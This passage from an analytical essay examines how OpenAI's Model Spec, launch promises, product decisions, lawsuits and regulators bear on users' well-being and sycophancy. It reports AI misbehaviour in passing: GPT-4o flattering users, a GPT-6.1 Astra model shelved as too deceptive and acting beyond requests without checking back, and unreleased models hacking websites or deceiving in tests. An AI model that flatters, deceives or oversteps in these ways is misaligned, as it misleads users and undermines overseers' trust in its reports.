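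The reasoning is weaker for what a model tells people. A model acting for humanity could override one person for the sake of others, and it can't consult the people it is supposed to benefit in the chat. When it advises a user, it can consult that user, who remains free to ignore the advice. OpenAI allows for this at root level, where a model "may politely push back" on a request that runs against the user's best interests, provided it respects the user's final decision. Without evidence to the contrary, the model should also assume that users have a weak preference for self-actualisation, kindness and truth.

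The word "may" permits a model to push back but doesn't require it to. A model that never raised the user's interests would often comply with this rule, though the rule against sycophancy would still require it to give honest criticism on request. The stronger duties concern harm. A model should speak up if it sees on video that the scaffolding above a user is about to collapse, and it must not encourage self-harm or delusions. For the most part, then, OpenAI set a minimum standard for protecting users' welfare and left anything beyond that to what users request.

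OpenAI can make user well-being its own goal without giving that goal to its models. Its argument against models that pursue the good on their own doesn't apply to a company measuring whether its product does good. OpenAI could choose between versions of ChatGPT by how users are doing months later, while each version simply answered questions and followed the Spec, much as a school can choose a textbook because pupils who use it learn more. This would need care, because a model rewarded for users' outcomes might learn to steer users.

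### The October 2026 rewrite

In OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explained that its models were taking more consequential actions and needed good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. It reorganised the Spec around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarised:

- Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and means understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them.
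- Harm minimisation means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for foreseeable consequences.
- Honesty and transparency cover what the model knows, what it does and what it is unsure about.
- Human agency means helping people get better at understanding their situation, making their own choices and acting on them.
- Care means taking account of the situation of anyone affected, respecting social and professional norms, and producing dependable work.

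The five do not include user well-being by name. Care comes closest, but OpenAI defines it more like a good accountant's care than a friend's. Human agency is relevant to reliance, since someone who can no longer make a decision without consulting ChatGPT has lost some ability to choose for themselves. OpenAI added its new guidance on agency as defaults. Newsroom America's summary lists no change to the rules on companionship or time on site.

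The rewrite is more explicit about approval. In a passage that Mowshowitz quoted, OpenAI wrote that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where people most need its abilities. It also warned that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it. But it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

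This comes close to the informed-desire account of well-being, but it leaves the reflecting to the user. ChatGPT could ask the user who chats every night whether he misses his friends, but it could not limit his use because it expects he would later be grateful. Mentioning a drawback he has overlooked doesn't take any choice away from him, so this also gives OpenAI a better answer to the charge of paternalism than its August 2025 statement did.

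OpenAI retired most of its detailed guidance on style, and a model should now adapt its style to what people prefer. OpenAI kept a stronger default for substance. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model can take a side when someone asks it to, but otherwise should approach questions objectively and not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. The experiments on quarrels support this distinction between style and substance, since a chatbot's approval affected how people judged their own conduct much more than its tone did.

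A new subsection on context covers how a model should use past conversations and memories. According to Mowshowitz, the model should adjust to what it knows about a user without overgeneralising. Of the instructions that bear on sycophancy, this may be the hardest to train. Knowing how a user votes helps a model recommend a podcast, but it is harmful when the user asks whether a statistic is true.

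Mowshowitz called the old Spec solid and thought the new one was similar in philosophy and practice. His main criticism was that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader how to handle hard cases. If he is right, the new Spec falls short of the standard OpenAI described in March, when it wrote that its examples usually sit near an important decision boundary. The angry email is an easy case, and a harder one would be a user who still prefers ChatGPT to his friends after thinking about it for a week.

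He also objected to OpenAI's removal of the user-level sections "Love humanity" and "Be curious," which he would have liked to see promoted. He argued that treating them as style guidance misunderstands them: "Loving humanity is not a 'style' to then retire." He has a point about the label, because an assistant that cares about people will notice things that no rule mentions. But the loss to users' welfare is probably small, because users and developers could already override both sections, and GPT-4o flattered people even while a well-intentioned Spec was in force.

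### How far the Spec runs ahead of the models

OpenAI usually aims for the Spec to describe its models' behavior zero to three months ahead of the present, rather than their current behavior, faults included, or an ideal for the distant future. The Spec includes what the models already do and what OpenAI has "concrete near-term plans to implement".

Taken at face value, that gives each rule a rough deadline. The section on real-world ties dates from October 27, 2025, so ChatGPT should largely have followed it by the end of January 2026. But OpenAI doesn't mark which rules describe current behaviour and which are still plans. When a model breaks a rule, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has yet to train the model to follow it or has tried and failed. OpenAI wrote in April 2025, October 2025 and October 2026 that its models did not yet fully reflect the Spec. Some gap may be unavoidable,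 since no training process covers every situation, but that statement would be true whether the gap was small or large.

OpenAI gave four reasons why a model's behaviour may differ from the Spec. Training may lag behind a new rule, may accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and can't cover every case that comes up in real use. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently elsewhere. The sycophantic update best fits the second reason, because the rule against sycophancy was already more than two months old and training had pushed the model away from it.

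OpenAI treats such conflicts as serious bugs, but it may fix them by changing either the model's behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec is sometimes right, because a rule can turn out to be bad, but OpenAI could also use this option to resolve a conflict by lowering the standard. The company publishes each edition, so anyone can compare them, as Mowshowitz did, and a weaker rule on flattery would at least be visible.

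With the March essay, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that tries to cover as many of the Spec's assertions as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI charted how well successive models complied with each section and concluded that alignment had improved broadly. It said the improvement was mostly genuine, though a small part came from judging older models by newer rules. For instance, a model from early 2025 could lose marks under a rule on companionship that OpenAI wrote after training it.

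A broad test of this kind is useful for finding rules that a model has misunderstood, but less useful for measuring an occasional fault. If the test included ten scenarios on sycophancy, a model that flatters the user in one out of every ten such conversations would still pass all ten 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). With hundreds of millions of users, even a far lower failure rate would affect many people. OpenAI also runs more targeted tests, including some for sycophancy, which are better suited to measuring how often such faults occur.

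People outside OpenAI can also test its models against the published rules. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, noted that OpenAI's specification covers both explicit safety limits and subjective traits such as empathy, and gives examples of answers that do and don't comply. That makes the rules on flattery and companionship easier to check than a promise to help people thrive. For example, an outsider can send a model a hundred bad haikus and count how often it mentions the syllable count. These tests can't show which reward signals OpenAI used to train the model, or whether OpenAI chose that version because people came back to it more often.

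## What binds OpenAI to its statements

An intention becomes a commitment when there is a penalty for abandoning it. For example, a man who tells his wife that he will stop smoking can commit himself by giving a friend $500 to donate to charity if he smokes again. A company's statement can become a commitment in the same way, if breaking it would lead to a cancelled launch, a lawsuit, a fine or public embarrassment. OpenAI may sincerely care about users' well-being and still drop the aim when it becomes inconvenient, if there is no penalty for doing so.

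Promises about procedure are the easiest to check, and OpenAI made several of them after it withdrew the April 2025 update.

### The promises of 2025

In its May 2, 2025 postmortem, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to stop a launch. It promised to do this based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under that rule, the testers who found the April update slightly off could have stopped it. OpenAI made three other checkable promises that day and added one about emotional reliance in October.

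| Promise | What would break it | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour problems can block a launch | Releasing a model with a serious known fault | Kept at least once, over deception |
| Sycophancy tests before release | Releasing a model without one | Kept for GPT-5, less clear since |
| An opt-in "alpha" test in some cases | Never holding one | Cannot be judged |
| Notice of every update, with its known limits | Changing a model without telling users | Kept in some cases |
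| Emotional reliance in standard safety tests | Releasing a model without testing for it | Kept |

OpenAI published sycophancy results within about three months, in the August 2025 system card for GPT-5. The new default model scored 0.052 and GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. OpenAI also wrote that it had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. That is some of the best evidence that concern for users' interests has affected how OpenAI trains its models, not only how it describes them. But OpenAI has not made sycophancy a fixed part of its published safety scores. Its October 2025 addendum on sensitive conversations lists 13 categories of disallowed content, and sycophancy isn't among them. OpenAI may test for sycophancy before every release, but people outside the company can't follow the results from one model to the next.

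The promise about reliance is easier to confirm. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it wrote that its safety review before deployment now covered emotional reliance. It has published reliance scores for many models since then.

OpenAI has also told users about some unflattering results, including GPT-5.1 Instant's lower reliance score and a "slight regression" on mental health. The regression is the kind of known limitation that the company had promised to explain. But checking whether OpenAI has fully kept that promise would require a list of every change to ChatGPT's models, including any unannounced ones.

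As for the alpha phase, OpenAI said only that it planned one "in some cases". No single release without one would break that promise.

### Whether behaviour has stopped a launch

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

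OpenAI's May 2025 list of behaviours that could block a launch included deception, so the company kept its word in this case, even though giving up a finished model is expensive. The case is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would handle flattery. Businesses don't want an agent that lies about its work, so a deceptive model is partly a commercial problem. A flattering model may sell better than an honest one, and OpenAI has not publicly cancelled a release because of flattery.

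Other risks have firmer rules. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had already defined the "critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. The system card says the framework required safeguards even for internal use of such a model.

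OpenAI's October 2025 addendum gives scores for emotional reliance but no minimum that a model must reach. GPT-5.1 Instant, which scored 0.945, would have failed a minimum of 0.95 but easily passed one of 0.90. Because OpenAI published no minimum, it neither kept nor broke a promise by releasing the model.

A later model, GPT-5.5 Instant, also did somewhat worse on reliance than the model before it. OpenAI described the declines as not statistically significant. That is reasonable to report, but statistical significance would be a weak rule for deciding launches. If bad answers on a 500-prompt test rise from 5% to 7%, the difference could easily be due to chance and would not count as significant, although the new model might really give 40% more bad answers. Three such two-point rises in a row would take the rate from 5% to 11% without any single step looking significant. Comparing each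 new model with the first one, or setting a fixed minimum score, would catch the decline.

OpenAI may have blocked launches without anyone outside the company knowing. A company that finds a candidate model too flattering would normally retrain it and release a better version without an announcement. The lack of a publicly known cancellation over flattery is therefore only weak evidence that the promise has no force.

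### GPT-4o's return and retirement

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It reversed that decision within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to GPT-5 and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

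Bringing GPT-4o back for paying subscribers met users' wishes and protected OpenAI's revenue, since losing those subscribers would have cost it the most. The effect on users' welfare was less clear, because GPT-4o had scored nearly three times as high as its replacement, GPT-5, on the company's own sycophancy test.

A sudden removal could also have hurt people. A novelist might lose a tool halfway through a book, and someone attached to the model would lose its company overnight. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described the distress some users still felt as the model's final retirement approached six months later. A slower withdrawal was therefore defensible on welfare grounds. But the reasons OpenAI gave concerned convenience and preference, not protecting attached users.

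OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026, that it would retire GPT-4o, and did so 15 days later, on February 13. It said that newer models had the improvements people had asked for and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If OpenAI based that figure on its roughly 800 million weekly users, it would be about 800,000 people. Only paying users could choose GPT-4o, and most users didn't pay, so the percentage understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it.

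OpenAI did not list sycophancy or reliance among its reasons for retiring GPT-4o. The retirement may have been good for some users, but OpenAI was giving up little by then, so it doesn't show that the company would give up something valuable for their sake. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, developers could still use GPT-4o through the API. Some attached users were already building replacements for themselves.

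The protest had a more lasting effect on later models. OpenAI wrote that the feedback "directly shaped" the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The added warmth may or may not explain GPT-5.1 Instant's lower reliance score, but a launch rule would have to settle trade-offs like the one between warmth and reliance.

### Adult mode and the well-being council

In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow sexually explicit conversations for adults, on the principle that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". The company planned to launch this "adult mode" in December, then postponed it to early 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

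OpenAI had also set up an expert council on well-being and AI. Its listed members include Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, a psychologist who studies technology and emotional well-being, and David Mohr, who studies how technology can help treat depression and anxiety. The members unanimously objected to adult mode when OpenAI briefed them on it in January 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make people unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access it.

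Reported error rates supported the second objection. OpenAI planned to keep minors out by estimating users' ages, but in tests the system misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to NDTV, which cited the same report. The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, put the system's error rate at about 10%.

The objection about dependence rested more on judgement, because the council warned of a possible effect without reporting a measured one. Adults have long read erotic novels without needing a company's permission, but ChatGPT, unlike a novel, can reply, remember the user and adapt to what they like.

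On January 29, OpenAI told users that it was still making progress toward a version of ChatGPT for adults. In early March it delayed the feature again to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely.

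By then OpenAI had several reasons to stop. Engineers had trouble getting the models to produce explicit material without also producing illegal scenarios. Some employees couldn't see how the feature served OpenAI's mission. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside", and The Next Web thought this objection might have been decisive.

The order of events makes it hard to credit the council with the result. OpenAI went ahead in January and gave up in March, when the feature looked like a poor investment. A company that cared only about profit could have done the same, while one that put well-being first would probably have paused in January or explained why its advisers were wrong. The advice may still have mattered, since a unanimous warning from OpenAI's own experts would look bad in court if someone were later harmed.

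OpenAI gave a welfare-related reason for holding back adult mode, telling the Financial Times that it would first conduct long-term research on "the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments". That makes it a little harder for OpenAI to change course, because critics could ask for the research. Adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

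### Tests by outsiders

Outsiders can embarrass a company by testing whether its product does what it promised. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with alerts to parents when a child might be in serious danger. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, had testers pose as teenagers to try it. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reported that no alert reached the linked parent account even after an hour of conversation about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder.

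Fowler wrote that some of the guardrails worked. A few staged conversations can't show how often real alerts fail, but even one such failure is informative when a company has promised a safety net. The group judged the chatbot an "unacceptable risk" to children, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026).

The testers could check the alerts because OpenAI had promised something specific and observable. To check its pledge not to optimise for time spent, they would need the company's records, which a court or regulator can demand.

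### Lawsuits over ChatGPT's design

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August in *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed suicide with him over months and that the company had designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had misused the product and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

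By March 2026, according to The Next Web, OpenAI faced at least eight suits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. It had told investors that these suits were among the top risks to its business. More followed, including one reported in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, in which a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints filed on October 13 and 14, 2026. Private individuals filed four of them, represented by the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and other lawyers. The organisation had already helped file a dozen suits in California's state courts, which have combined many of them into one coordinated proceeding. Another complaint, a proposed class action, concerns children's data.

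The other eight came from the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had brought a similar case in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to increase engagement and build dependence.

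These are allegations, and the eight state cases were only weeks old in early December. Manipulation will be harder to prove than the claim that some models flattered people, which OpenAI admits but describes as a mistake. To show that the company wanted people to become dependent, the states would need evidence of what its staff knew and intended. Testers' objections before the April launch and internal messages about daily users could help them. OpenAI could point to its quick rollback and its later work on reliance in its defense.

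A family can win a lawsuit over a dangerous design even if OpenAI never promised anything, but a lawsuit over misleading customers depends on what the company said. If OpenAI says that it doesn't optimise for time spent, a lawyer can use any company records showing that it does as evidence that the statement was false. A claim that ChatGPT helps people "thrive" is much harder to disprove, and courts often treat such language as ordinary salesmanship.

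That gives a cautious company a reason to make fewer or vaguer promises. But vague promises protect it only partly, because the states are also challenging OpenAI's broad claims that its product is safe, trustworthy and reliable.

### Federal and state regulators

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them. Under the agency's usual standard, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. The FTC can apply these rules to ChatGPT without a special law on chatbots.

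In September 2025, the FTC ordered OpenAI and six other companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies make money from engagement and how they test the chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. The FTC issued the orders under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law.

The FTC went further on October 14, 2026, when it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas, which it uses to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that each was more than 50 pages long and that the agency requested marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking for possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

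The investigation grew out of incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, and it may never cover engagement. But the agency could use the marketing materials and the internal documents to compare what OpenAI told the public about its safeguards with what the company did.

A company's first FTC case over deception usually ends in an order about future conduct, and the company pays penalties if it breaks that order. Such an order could make one of OpenAI's voluntary pledges a legal duty. If it covered the pledge on time spent, for example, OpenAI could no longer drop the pledge by publishing new principles.

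In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies about sycophantic and delusional answers. They asked the companies to let independent experts test models before release and publish the findings without company approval. That would make OpenAI's claims much easier to check, but OpenAI could decline without breaking any law. The states that signed could still sue under their existing consumer protection laws.

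### California's law on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to chatbots that give human-like answers, can meet a person's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT arguably falls under the law because it can remember its users and some of them consider it a friend, although OpenAI doesn't sell it as a companion.

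As enacted, SB 243 has four main requirements for a company that runs such a chatbot:

- It must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise.
- It must have a procedure for conversations about suicide and publish the details.
- If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. It must also take steps to keep sexually explicit material from them.
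- From July 2027, it must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. This gives companies a financial reason to fulfill the duties, because a company that ignores them could owe money to many users.

But the law requires little of OpenAI when the user is an adult who knows that ChatGPT is a machine and isn't suicidal. Even if the nightly user were 15, his 45-minute chats would never trigger the three-hour reminder. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a provision that would have required companies to keep chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a technique that encourages people to keep coming back.
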